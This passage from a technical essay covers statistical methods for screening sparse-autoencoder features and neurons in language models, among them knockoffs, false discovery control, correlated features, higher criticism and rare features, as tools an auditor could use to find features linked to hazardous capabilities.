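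Shuffling the labels shows how many features would pass if none were related to the label. It can't identify features that track an accidental difference between the two kinds of prompt, because shuffling also breaks the link between those features and the label.

### Knockoffs

An unimportant feature can also pass because it is correlated with an important one. Barber and Candès introduced knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the features, in 2015 to address this problem. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the originals, and each copy has the same correlation with every other original feature as its own original does. Once the real features are known, the copies add no information about the label.

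The auditor fits one regression to the originals and copies together. For each feature j, the statistic W_j is the absolute value of its coefficient minus the absolute value of its copy's coefficient. An unimportant feature is interchangeable with its copy, so W_j is equally likely to be positive or negative. For an important feature, W_j should be large and positive.

The negative values therefore show how many false alarms to expect among the positive ones. To aim for a false discovery rate of 10%, meaning that on average at most 10% of the selected features are false alarms, the auditor finds the smallest t for which

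(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1,

and keeps every feature with W of at least t. If 50 features are at or above t and four are at or below −t, the ratio is 5/50, which just meets the target.

Building the copies requires knowing the joint distribution of all the features. For 12 million features, the covariance matrix alone has 1.4 × 10¹⁴ entries, and 4,000 prompts are far too few to estimate it, so an auditor has to reduce the number of features first.

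### Knockoffs on Pythia-70M

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied knockoffs to features from one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation, out of 32,768, and built copies of them from a normal distribution with the same covariance. At a 10% target, the method selected 129 features with W of at least 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or less.

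The first weakness is the activity filter, which discarded more than 98% of the features before any test. It didn't use the labels, so it doesn't bias the false discovery rate among the remaining 512. But it tends to remove features that rarely fire. The least active feature among Enkhbayar's ten strongest fires on 6.5% of sentences, with an average strength of about 1.5 when it fires. A feature that fires on one sentence in a thousand would need a strength of 98 to have the same average across all sentences. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the filter may miss rare but important features.

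Filtering by activity also favours features that are almost always on. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) ranked features by how often they fire and found that every supposedly "most interpretable" one had "the" as its top token. The study chooses features on one part of the data, tests them on another, and compares each with three control features of similar average activation.

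The copies also imitate the originals poorly. Autoencoder features are never negative and are often exactly zero, whereas copies drawn from a normal distribution have many negative values and almost no exact zeros. A feature that fires on 5% of sentences is therefore easy to tell from its copy, but the guarantee requires the two to be interchangeable. The actual false discovery rate could be above or below 10%.

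Enkhbayar reports a classification accuracy of 77.4%, but only on the sentences used to fit the classifier. In the main text, Enkhbayar attributes this accuracy to a classifier that used all 512 features and their copies, but in a figure caption, to one that used only the selected features. The difference matters because a least-squares classifier fitted to 1,024 columns of pure noise would get about 72% of 4,096 balanced training labels right, compared with about 57% for 129 columns. The penalty in Enkhbayar's regression would reduce such overfitting, but measuring by how much would require held-out sentences.

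Enkhbayar also reports that the selected features score 5.4 times as high as the rejected ones, but this result is partly circular because the method selected them for their high scores. The experiment used a single random seed. Different random copies would give a somewhat different list, and repeating the procedure with other seeds would show which of the 129 features appear regularly.

A better design would replace the activity filter with a screen that uses the label. Pang and Xia argue that fixed list lengths such as n/log n let in many false alarms. They propose a two-step method that combines screening with knockoffs, and prove that it controls the false discovery rate and has the sure screening property under certain conditions. An auditor could screen all 12 million features on half of 4,000 prompts, then build knockoff copies of the top 482 and test them on the other half. The first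 step would still miss about 36% of features with a true correlation of 0.10.

Passing such a test would not show that a feature influences the model. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) makes this point about Enkhbayar's work, among others. Guo, Li and Chen used a different method that also targets the false discovery rate to select features in four models, and estimated the effect of steering with each feature. The typical effect was only 3% to 5% of what a regression on the feature's activity implied.

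### False discoveries and misses

Controlling the false discovery rate limits wasted follow-up work. At a 10% target, about nine in ten of the features that an auditor reads about and steers should be real. The rate does not account for features left off the list, so an empty list has a false discovery rate of zero.

Enkhbayar nevertheless concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% do not. The second claim does not follow, because the rejected features may include many real but weak signals. Enkhbayar also describes the features with the most negative W as misleading, but under this method, unimportant features should have negative values half the time.

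Rejection by stability selection is also weak evidence that a feature is irrelevant. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) points out that an excluded feature may carry the same information as a selected one, or may matter only in combination with another feature.

Carlson gives an example of why researchers want to control false discoveries. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 features are really affected, and that tests at the usual 5% level find all of them. The tests will also pick out about 495 unaffected features, so 83% of the discoveries are false.

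A safety auditor might still prefer the list of about 595 features. Suppose a stricter method returns 20 features, of which 18 are real. Its false discovery rate is 10%, but it misses 82 of the 100 real features. At five minutes per feature, the longer list takes about 50 hours to read and the shorter one less than two, a difference of about six eight-hour days. OpenAI's search steered with 1,000 features, so a list of 595 is short enough to test.

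Knockoffs have a further drawback when few features matter. With a 10% target, the method cannot select fewer than ten features, because the 1 in the formula's numerator must be at most a tenth of the number selected. Suppose a dangerous capability depends on three features, all with a much larger W than the rest. The method can report them only alongside at least seven unimportant features. For a list of ten, the seven features with the next largest absolute values of W must all have a positive W, which happens less than 1% of the time. Otherwise, the auditor almost always gets an empty list.

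## What happens when features are correlated

Knockoffs can distinguish an important feature from one that merely resembles it, but they need a list of hundreds of features, and a screen can fail to produce that list when features are strongly correlated. Cheng and colleagues had this problem when they applied their method to the 1000 Genomes Project, a public catalogue of human genetic variation.

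### A screen that kept millions of markers

The data cover 1,092 people from 14 populations on four continents. For each person, the table records 36,781,560 markers, which are positions where people's DNA can differ.

Under the size rule, 1,092 rows allow blocks of about 967,000 markers, so the data would need 39 blocks. The threshold would be a correlation of about 0.15, and about 27 markers would pass by chance if the markers were independent and unrelated to the label. The screens that were run, one for membership of each population, kept between 233,483 and 6,416,283 markers. A regression on that many markers can fit all 1,092 labels perfectly, leaving no residual, so the screening stopped after one pass.

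Many of the markers that survived repeated the same information. Cheng and colleagues took the 20,260 markers that had passed at least nine of the 14 screens, less than 0.06% of the 36.8 million total. They then calculated the two leading principal components, which are the weighted sums of these markers that vary most between people. The 1,092 people formed much the same pattern when plotted on these two components as they did when all the markers were used.

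To test prediction, Cheng and colleagues twice split the people at random, screening 983 and holding back the other 109. The screens kept about 13 million markers for each split. Forward selection, which adds one marker at a time according to how much it improves the fit, then cut these to 183 and 179. Classifiers built on the short lists put 50 and 60 of the 109 people in the right population. Classifiers that predicted only the continent were right for 98 and 95. Cheng and colleagues think the lower scores for population probably reflect how similar some of the populations are.

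If a thousand markers carry the same information, forward selection picks one of them, and the other 999 then add nothing to the prediction. Which one it picks depends on small chance variations in the sample. This hardly matters for predicting ancestry, but an auditor who wants to suppress a capability needs to know about the other 999.

### Why genetic markers vary together

People inherit DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring markers tend to stay together for many generations. This correlation fades with distance along the chromosome. In a sample of mixed ancestry, even markers on different chromosomes are correlated, because populations with separate histories differ in how common certain markers are on every chromosome.

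Geneticists deal with neighbouring markers by treating a region of DNA as a single finding. They usually report the strongest marker in each region, then fit the region's markers jointly to look for the one responsible. They often end up with a short list of candidates, because analysis cannot separate two markers that always occur together in the sample.

Ancestry causes false positives in studies of disease. If the patients come from one population more often than the healthy comparison group does, every marker that is more common in that population will be correlated with the disease. Researchers usually correct for this by including the leading principal components in each regression. Some studies instead compare siblings, who share the same ancestry.

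Ancestry was the label in Cheng and colleagues' data, so the same correction would have removed what they were looking for. An auditor who corrects for a shared cause may likewise remove what they are looking for if that cause is part of the capability.

### Near-copies among learned features

Features in a language model also have close relatives, but there is no chromosome to show which features are neighbours.

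One source of related features is feature splitting, in which a general feature in a small set turns into several narrower ones in a larger set, as with the eleven San Francisco features in Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first and found that features often break down into combinations of features from a smaller set. Two features that share a component are likely to fire on some of the same texts.

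In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found 114,762 parent–child pairs among 131,072 features of an embedding model, which turns a whole text into a single vector. That is almost one pair for every feature. One chain runs from food to potatoes to hash browns. If a parent fires on 10% of texts and its child fires on 1%, only when the parent does, their correlation is 0.30.

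Related features can also fail to fire together. In absorption, a specific feature fires instead of a general one on some inputs where the general one should fire. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found that, in a set of 512 features, a feature for the initial letter "a" fired on 96% of inputs beginning with "ab" and 99% of those beginning with "as". In a set of 2,048, the corresponding feature fired on only 24% and 39%, because separate features for "ab" and "as" fired instead on most of the rest.

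Absorption could hide a general hazard feature from a screen. Suppose the feature would fire on 90% of dangerous prompts and 10% of harmless ones, giving it a correlation of 0.80 with the label. If narrower features fire in its place on three-quarters of its dangerous prompts, its correlation drops to 0.17. The screen would still find three narrow features that each fire on a quarter of the dangerous prompts and no harmless ones, because each would have a correlation of 0.38. But if a hundred narrow features split the same prompts, each would have a correlation of only 0.06, and most would fail the threshold of 0.104 in the biosecurity example.

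The letter feature recovered in the largest sets, which had room for both the general feature and the specific ones. The dip also disappeared when Peng, Kleinberg and Garg let the smaller sets use as many features per text as the largest ones. An auditor choosing among several sets should therefore consider both the size of each set and how many features it allows to be active at once.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that many features that fire on more than 10% of tokens come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. The autoencoder uses both features in such a pair to represent a single line in activation space. They didn't observe pairs with nearly identical directions, which would be redundant. In a screen, one member of an opposed pair may rise on dangerous prompts while the other falls. Ranking by absolute correlation can then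 put both on the list, although they carry the same information.

Retraining the autoencoder also changes which features the auditor has to search. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features each on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Only 30% of the features were shared. Autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features per token varied more between runs than the older kind that penalises total activation. An auditor could screen two such sets of features separately and look for findings that recur. Merging the sets into one table instead would create about 39,000 pairs of very similar features.

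Peng, Kleinberg and Garg got a more encouraging result. About 70% of the directions in sets of 4,096 features had a match in every larger set they trained, up to 131,072 features. The two results are compatible because a small set contains mostly common features, while a large one also contains many rare ones. Common features were more likely to persist from one size to the next. A feature for a narrow hazard is probably rare, so it is more likely to be unstable.

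### Topic, style and language

The counterpart of ancestry is any property of a prompt that affects many features at once, such as its subject, language or formality. If dangerous and harmless prompts differ in one of these properties, thousands of features can pass the screen together.

Suppose half of the 2,546 prompts in the biosecurity example are written in a technical style. Suppose also that 10,000 features respond weakly to this style and have nothing else in common, so that every pair has a correlation of 0.1. Each feature then has a correlation of about 0.32 with the style. The next table shows how many of these features would pass the threshold of 0.104 if the style were more common among dangerous prompts and none of the features responded to danger itself.

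| Technical style, dangerous prompts | Technical style, harmless prompts | Correlation of style with label | Features passing, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.2 | 150 |
| 65% | 35% | 0.3 | 3,100 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.4 | 8,800 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.5 | 9,980 |

A small imbalance does almost no harm, but somewhere between 60% and 65% the list goes from manageable to useless. Screening the residual helps only below that point. At 60%, the 150 survivors account for about 94% of the variation in style, so regressing on them removes most of style's influence on later passes, but the 150 false alarms stay on the list. At 65%, there are more survivors than prompts, and the algorithm stops after one pass, as it did with the genetic data.

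Matching each dangerous question with a harmless one prevents this only for the properties the auditor thought to match, and some properties are hard to anticipate. For example, Sun and colleagues describe dense features that seem to follow whatever a passage is mainly about. In one text, a pair of these features switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer, and in another, the same pair switched between healthcare and a press conference.

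They tested this by steering Gemma 2 2B towards one member of a pair or the other. A language model then judged which member's example texts the output resembled. The judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same passage, and 53% to 80% when they came from other passages. Such a feature could correlate with danger in one collection of prompts and mean something else in the next, which is another reason to confirm survivors on a different kind of text.

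### What correlation does to the guarantee

For the 10,000 style features, the largest eigenvalue in Fan and Lv's Condition 4 is about 1,000. With n = 2,546 prompts, that is about n^0.88, so τ is about 0.88. Since 2κ + τ must be below 1, κ must be below 0.06. The weakest important feature would then need a signal of at least n^(−0.06), or roughly 0.63. These figures assume that the theorem's unknown constants equal one, so they only illustrate how tight the limit on κ is.

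Keeping more features than prompts avoids that restriction but requires a very long list. Among uncorrelated features, at most 100 can have a true correlation of 0.1 or more with the label. Adding the 10,000 style features raises the maximum to 10,100, since they may all be correlated with the label through style.

The genetic data are far outside the theorem's range. Cheng and colleagues' longest list had 6.4 million markers with correlations of at least 0.15, so the largest eigenvalue in the sample must be at least 144,000. It would be about 34,000 in a table of the same shape with independent markers. An eigenvalue of 144,000 is about n^1.7, and the theorem cannot hold when the exponent is 1 or more.

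Near-copies also make chance false alarms come in bursts. If the features in the seven-block biosecurity screen came in groups of 100 exact copies, about 95% of screens would have no false alarms and the rest would have at least 100. A hundred survivors would be overwhelming evidence of something real if the features were independent, but with copies they could all come from one coincidence. The auditor could shuffle the labels many times to estimate how often such bursts occur.

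Methods that fit features jointly have the opposite problem, because they split their selections among copies of the same feature. Suppose the table contains ten copies of an important feature, and a lasso picks one of them more or less at random in each half-sample. The lasso finds the signal every time, but each copy appears in only about a tenth of the half-samples, so stability selection with a 60% threshold would drop all ten. Cheng and colleagues' rule is less strict because it requires only two appearances. If a selection method picked one of the ten copies in each of 20 partitions, about six of them would appear at least twice and survive.

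Random partitioning helps with correlated features because it usually separates them. Running a regression within each block would require splitting the 12 million live features into more than 4,700 blocks. With that many blocks, the chance that at least two of eleven near-copies share a block is about 1%. When a copy is in a block without the others, as it almost always is, the regression attributes the full signal to it.

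### Correlation-guided blocks

Sometimes related features need to be in the same block. Kang and colleagues give an example with 1,000 features, each pair with a correlation of 0.5. The outcome is 0.5X₁ − X₂ plus noise. Because the two effects partly cancel, X₁ has no marginal correlation with the outcome, while each of the 998 unimportant features is correlated with it. They divide the features into blocks of five and fit a regression in each. The table gives the coefficients such regressions would approach with unlimited data, calculated from their set-up.

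| | X₁ | X₂ | Largest unimportant coefficient (absolute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature alone | 0 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| X₁ and X₂ in different blocks | 0.33 | −0.92 | 0.17 |
| X₁ and X₂ in the same block | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.08 |

Any division into blocks makes X₁ visible, and putting it in the same block as X₂ makes it stand out far more. In this example, the auditor would have to know in advance that the two belong together, because all the correlations are equal and so can't be used to identify the pair.

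When correlations differ, Kang and colleagues propose using them to form the blocks. They set the distance between two features to 1 minus their absolute correlation, cluster the features by this distance, and cap the block size at a multiple of √n, where √n is about 50 for 2,546 prompts. If the features form separate groups with strong correlation inside each, the procedure can recover those groups.

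These correlations don't depend on the labels, so an auditor can estimate them from any amount of ordinary text, which is an advantage over a geneticist. For 12 million features and 100,000 texts, calculating all 7.2 × 10¹³ correlations would take about two hours on hardware that does 10¹⁵ multiplications a second, not counting the time to move the data. Storing them all would take hundreds of terabytes, so the auditor would keep only the large ones. But features may be related differently on dangerous prompts than on ordinary text.

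Guided blocks also bring near-copies together, which makes their coefficients in a joint regression imprecise. If two features have a correlation of 0.99, the variance of each coefficient is about 50 times what it would be without the other feature, so its standard error is about seven times as large. The auditor should merge near-copies first and use guided blocks for features that are related but distinct.

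### Removing what features share

Another approach is to remove the correlation before forming blocks. The matrix that Wang, Dunson and Leng use for this averages over all p features, so multiplying by it removes widespread correlation much better than local correlation. If all 12 million live features shared a correlation of 0.1 because of style, the multiplication would cut it to less than 0.001. If only 10,000 of them shared it, the correlation would fall only to about 0.08, and those 10,000 features are enough to swamp a screen.

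Kang and colleagues suggest another correction for when correlation between blocks is a problem. They run a principal component analysis, as geneticists do for ancestry, and pick the features that contribute most to the leading components. They then subtract from every other feature the part that these features can predict, and screen what remains.

Both methods can remove the signal along with the nuisance. When half the prompts concern biological hazards and half do not, the difference between the halves may be a leading component. The auditor can guard against this by calculating the components from harmless prompts only, so that they capture style, length and ordinary topics but not the difference between the halves. When the auditor can measure a nuisance directly, such as language or length, subtracting its effect is simpler and safer.

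### Scoring clusters of features

The auditor could also give each cluster of related features a single score, as the geneticists do with regions. This can recover a signal that splitting has spread across several features. Suppose eleven features each have a true correlation of 0.05 with the label and are uncorrelated with one another. Tested individually, each has a 0.3% chance of passing the 0.104 threshold, but their average has a correlation of 0.17 with the label and would pass more than 99% of the time. If the eleven features instead have correlations of 0.3 with one another, they repeat much of the same information, and their average has a correlation of only 0.08 with the label.

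Averaging weakens the signal when only one member of a cluster matters. A feature with a correlation of 0.20 would easily pass alone, but averaging it with ten unrelated features gives a cluster score of only 0.06. The auditor should therefore score both clusters and single features, and keep anything that passes either way.

Grouping features by how often they fire together would find near-copies and most parent–child pairs. It would miss the link between a general feature and the specific ones that have absorbed its cases, because these seldom fire together. Their directions still show the link. In the set of 2,048, for example, the direction of the "ab" feature contains a sizeable part of the direction for "a". Comparing directions would also reveal the opposed pairs, which an auditor can combine by subtracting one member from the other, since averaging them would cancel the signal.

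### Would neurons be easier to screen?

Some of these problems come from the autoencoder. A model's neurons don't change when someone trains another autoencoder, so two auditors who screen the same model would have the same columns. Researchers turned away from neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things, but several studies from late 2026 dispute this.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Each neuron has two poles, its positive and negative activations. Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one job.

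In the companion study *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations from a Qwen model at each step, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its top 3% and bottom 3% of activations. This favours taking the largest and smallest value in each prompt rather than an average, which the weak activations would dominate.

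There are also fewer neurons than features, about 459,000 in Llama 3.1 8B, or 917,000 poles. With 2,546 prompts, they would all fit in one block, and the threshold would be 0.098, compared with 0.108 for 12 million live features screened together. A feature with a true correlation of 0.10 would have a 54% chance of passing instead of 35%. This comparison assumes the signal is equally strong in neurons and features, which may not be true.

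Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so an auditor might understand each one, but each might correlate only weakly with the label.

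The spread may get worse in larger models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in error within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises about twentyfold.

Neurons can be redundant too. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly matter on the same prompts. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing any one of them does almost no damage, but removing all six changes most predictions.

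A screen could use such groups as ready-made clusters. Neurons that often matter will often matter together by chance. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this, and an auditor who groups features by how often they fire together would need a similar correction. The paper's groups explain at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, so a screen that scored only these groups would miss most of what the model does.

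In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. They chose the neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the model's output, without training on labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. This supports using neurons as candidates in a screen, but it doesn't show that a correlation screen would select the right ones.

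One neuron from the first study, in Llama 3.1 8B, adds the name "John" whether a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, or about who wrote the fourth Gospel. A screen of cybersecurity prompts could rank this neuron highly if several of the prompts mentioned the tool. Suppressing the neuron might then stop the model from naming the tool without removing its knowledge of password cracking.

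## Signals that are weak, rare or missing from the feature set

A screen keeps a column, whether a neuron or an autoencoder feature, only if its correlation with the label stands out from chance. If signals are so weak that κ reaches ½, Fan and Lv's guarantee no longer holds, and the auditor cannot rely on any single score. Many weak signals together may still be detectable in the table as a whole. The screen misses other signals because the feature fires on too few prompts, the feature set has no column for the concept, or no prompt elicits the relevant capability.

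### Knowing that a signal exists without knowing where

In 1976 the statistician John Tukey told his students about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 of them were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would have produced 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed a second test, which he called higher criticism, to check whether the number of significant results is itself surprising.

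Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, extended the idea from one significance level to a whole range of them. For p features, their statistic is

HC = max over α of √p × (share of features significant at level α − α) / √(α(1 − α)).

The formula divides the excess of significant results over the number expected by chance by the typical size of a chance fluctuation. Tukey used only α = 0.05 and suggested treating a value of 2 or more as evidence of a real effect somewhere among the tests. The value for the psychologist's tests is about −0.4.

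An auditor can calculate the statistic from an ordinary screen. Multiplying each feature's correlation by √n gives a z-score, which the auditor converts to a p-value, the probability that chance alone would give a score at least as high. The auditor then sorts the p-values, evaluates the formula at each one and takes the largest result. Taking the largest of many results makes a high value more likely by chance, so the cut-off must be higher than Tukey's 2. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, put the 5% cut-off at 3.3 for 125,000 tests, using a version of the statistic that ignores p-values below one divided by the number of tests. The cut-off rises very slowly with the number of tests.

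In one of their simulations, a thousand out of a million scores had a mean of 2 instead of 0. The statistic clearly separated these data from pure noise, and the expected counts above 3.5 show why. Chance alone puts about 232 of the million scores above 3.5, give or take 15, and the thousand signals add about 67. That excess is more than four times the usual fluctuation, so some of the scores must be signals. But only about 22% of the scores above 3.5 belong to signals, and nothing in the scores shows which ones. A threshold strict enough to let through one false alarm on average would keep only about three of the thousand signals.

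### The detection boundary

There is a limit to how weak signals can be before even joint detection fails. Suppose that p^(1−θ) of the p features are signals, with θ between ½ and 1, and that each signal has an average z-score of √(2a log p). Joint detection is possible if a is greater than

- θ − ½, when θ is at most ¾
- (1 − √(1 − θ))², when θ is above ¾.

*Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) credits Ingster and Jin with finding this boundary independently. As p grows, the best test's chances of a false alarm and of a miss both shrink to zero above the boundary, while no test does better than guessing below it. Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the boundary without requiring the number or strength of the signals as inputs.

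Identifying which features carry signals requires stronger signals than detecting that some exist. *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (Jin and Ke, 2014) gives two further boundaries, one for finding most of the signals and one for listing them all without error. The next table applies all three boundaries to a set of 33,554,432 independent features. Each cell gives the z-score a signal needs, followed by the equivalent correlation across 2,546 prompts.

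| Number of signals | To detect jointly | To find most | To list exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 (0.074) | 5.5 (0.109) | 8.0 (0.159) |
| 100 | 2.8 (0.056) | 5.0 (0.100) | 8.9 (0.177) |
| 1,000 | 1.9 (0.037) | 4.6 (0.090) | 9.6 (0.190) |

The first row follows from the size of the highest chance score and the spread among the signals. The highest of 34 million chance scores is roughly √(2 log p) = 5.9, and in a group of ten signals, chance puts the highest and lowest scores roughly √(2 log 10) = 2.1 above and below the average. To detect the group, the auditor needs only its highest score to reach the highest chance score, so an average of 5.9 − 2.1 ≈ 3.7 is enough. To list all ten exactly, the auditor needs even the lowest score to exceed every chance score, which takes an average of 5.9 + 2.1 ≈ 8.0. Adding signals widens this spread, which makes the group easier to detect but harder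 to list exactly.

Between the first two boundaries, the auditor can detect that signals exist but cannot usefully locate them. According to Jin and Ke, even the best list in this range contains about as many mistakes as there are signals, which is no better than an empty list. Gao and Stoev (2018), in *Fundamental Limits of Exact Support Recovery in High Dimensions*, prove that below the third boundary no threshold, even one chosen from the data, gives a perfect list. This holds for many kinds of dependence between the errors.

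These boundaries describe what happens as p grows without limit, and real searches need stronger signals. With ten signals at an average score of 3.7, a test of the highest score at the 5% level would detect that signals are present only about 18% of the time. Raising that to 90% requires an average of about 5.1, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.101. That is almost as high as the 0.104 threshold in the biosecurity example, so joint detection gains little when there are this few signals. In theory, higher criticism has no advantage over testing the highest score when θ is above ¾, and θ is 0.87 here.

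The gain is larger with a thousand signals. If their average z-score is 2.8 (a correlation of 0.055), about 14 of them score above 5, in addition to the 10 or so scores expected there by chance. That excess is large enough to detect, but the other 986 or so signals can't be distinguished from chance scores.

Jin and Ke report that in some settings with rare and weak signals, the best classifier requires a very high false discovery rate, because only a long list of features includes almost all the useful ones. An auditor who wants to find the signals themselves should therefore accept a long list.

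### Why "no signal anywhere" is the wrong hypothesis

Higher criticism tests the hypothesis that no feature is related to the label. In a language model this hypothesis is always false, because some harmless feature tracks the topic, style or source of the prompts. Careful matching weakens these relationships, but higher criticism is designed to detect weak ones.

Suppose the hazardous questions are slightly more formal than the harmless ones, and this gives 100,000 of the 34 million features a correlation of 0.02 with the label. None of these features would stand out in a screen. Chance alone would produce about 45,300 scores above 3, with a standard deviation of 213, and these features would add about 2,200 more. The statistic would be around 10, which is overwhelming evidence of a signal, even though the signal comes entirely from the difference in formality.

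Geneticists have a related problem, because the scores of unrelated genes often spread more or less widely than theory predicts. In their review, Donoho and Jin follow a suggestion by the statistician Bradley Efron and rescale the scores using their observed mean and standard deviation. They then apply higher criticism to 3,571 genes from 38 leukaemia patients and get a value of 6.1. Simulated noise gives a p-value of about 0.00005, while shuffling each gene's values among the patients gives about 0.01. Both suggest a real signal, but the strength of the evidence depends heavily on how the analyst models chance.

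Correlated features make that choice even harder. The same review reports that plain higher criticism can perform badly when correlations are strong. It also describes a version that transforms the scores first, for use when the correlations are known or well estimated. A cut-off based on shuffled labels would account for features that are near-copies of each other, but not for a real difference in style.

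A control comparison would be more informative. The auditor could prepare two sets of harmless questions in the same way as the hazardous and harmless halves, and calculate the statistic for the difference between them. If it is as high for the two harmless sets as for the real comparison, the real signal may only reflect the usual difference between two sets of questions. If it is much higher for the real comparison, the hazardous half differs in some further way, but the auditor still has to find out which features differ and whether they matter.

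### Features that fire on few prompts

A strong relationship can also go unnoticed because the feature is rare. Suppose that half the prompts are hazardous, and that a feature fires with equal strength on a share f of the hazardous prompts and never on harmless ones. It fires on f/2 of all prompts, so its covariance with the label is f/2 − (f/2)(½) = f/4. Dividing by the two standard deviations, √((f/2)(1 − f/2)) and ½, gives a correlation of

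√(f / (2 − f)).

The table applies this to the biosecurity example, which has 1,273 hazardous questions.

| Hazardous questions on which the feature fires | Share, f | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.044 |
| 10 | 0.8% | 0.063 |
| 20 | 1.6% | 0.089 |
| 28 | 2.2% | 0.105 |
| 50 | 3.9% | 0.142 |
| 100 | 7.9% | 0.202 |

To pass the threshold of 0.104, the feature must fire on at least 28 hazardous questions, or 2.2% of them. A feature for one dangerous technique that comes up in only ten questions cannot pass, even if it fires on all ten and on nothing else.

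The feature must fire on even more questions if its strength varies. If the standard deviation of its strength when it fires equals the mean, it must fire on about 55 hazardous questions. The auditor can avoid this increase by recording only whether each feature fired.

The number of prompts a feature must fire on to be detected hardly depends on how many prompts the auditor collects. If a feature fires on k of n prompts, all of them hazardous, its correlation is √(k/(n − k)), which is close to √(k/n) when k is small. The threshold also falls in proportion to 1/√n, so k must be roughly the square of the threshold's z-score, which here is 5.25² ≈ 28. Adding a few dozen prompts on the right subject can therefore be enough to detect a rare feature, but adding thousands on other subjects doesn't help.

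This favours narrow searches. Suppose the auditor writes 100 prompts about a single dangerous technique and 100 harmless counterparts. The threshold for the whole set of 34 million features rises to about 0.40, but a feature that fires on 60 of the hazardous prompts has a correlation of 0.65 and would pass easily. The same feature would go undetected in a broad set of questions that mentioned the technique ten times. However, the auditor has to think of the technique in advance.

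A different score would not remove the limit. If an unrelated feature fires on 25 prompts in a balanced set, the chance that all 25 are hazardous is about 1 in 2²⁵, or 1 in 34 million. Among 34 million such features, we would expect one to fire only on hazardous prompts by chance, and no test could distinguish it from a real feature with the same record.

Mukherjee, Pillai and Lin (2015), in *Hypothesis testing for high-dimensional sparse binary regression*, prove a general version of this for yes-or-no labels. In their simplest design, each feature is nonzero on its own separate group of examples. If fewer than about √p of the p features matter, and the groups are much smaller than log p, every test fails as p grows, however strongly the features affect the label. With continuous outcomes and normal noise, a strong enough effect is always detectable. The difference arises because a yes-or-no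 label carries little information, so strengthening a feature's effect changes nothing once the label is certain to be 1.

Rare genetic variants motivated their work. They describe a study of 3,476 people that found 93 variants in three genes, about half of which appeared in only one person. If a variant has one carrier, the data can show only whether that person was ill or healthy. An auditor can learn equally little from a feature that fires on only one prompt in the table.

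### Rare features and the moment condition

Rare features also make it harder to meet the condition in Cheng and colleagues' first theorem, which limits the average sixth power of every feature's standardised values. If a rare feature fires with equal strength on a share r of prompts, its standardised value is about 1/√r each time it fires. The sixth power of that value is about 1/r³, and averaging over all prompts gives about 1/r².

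The average is 15 for a normal distribution, but about 73 for a feature that fires on 10% of prompts, about 9,700 for one that fires on 1%, and about 6.5 million for one that fires on a single prompt out of 2,546. A large feature set will nearly always include some features that fire only once in the auditor's sample. The largest average therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of prompts, so collecting more prompts makes the violation worse.

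With balanced labels, violating the condition does little harm in practice. A feature that fires on one prompt has a correlation of only 0.02 with the label, so it cannot produce a false alarm.

Unbalanced labels are a bigger problem. Suppose that only 20 of the 2,546 prompts are hazardous, and that a million unrelated features fire on one prompt each. By chance, about 7,900 of them fire on a hazardous prompt, which gives each a correlation of 0.22 with the label. All of these would pass the formula threshold of 0.104, which is supposed to produce fewer than one false alarm per block. An auditor with few hazardous prompts should therefore keep the two halves equal in size, or set the threshold by shuffling the labels.

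### Features that fail to fire

So far we have assumed that a feature fires whenever its concept appears. Real features sometimes fail to fire, and a person who reads only the texts that activate a feature cannot see the ones it missed. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 texts that activate a feature and asked a language model to write ten similar texts. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

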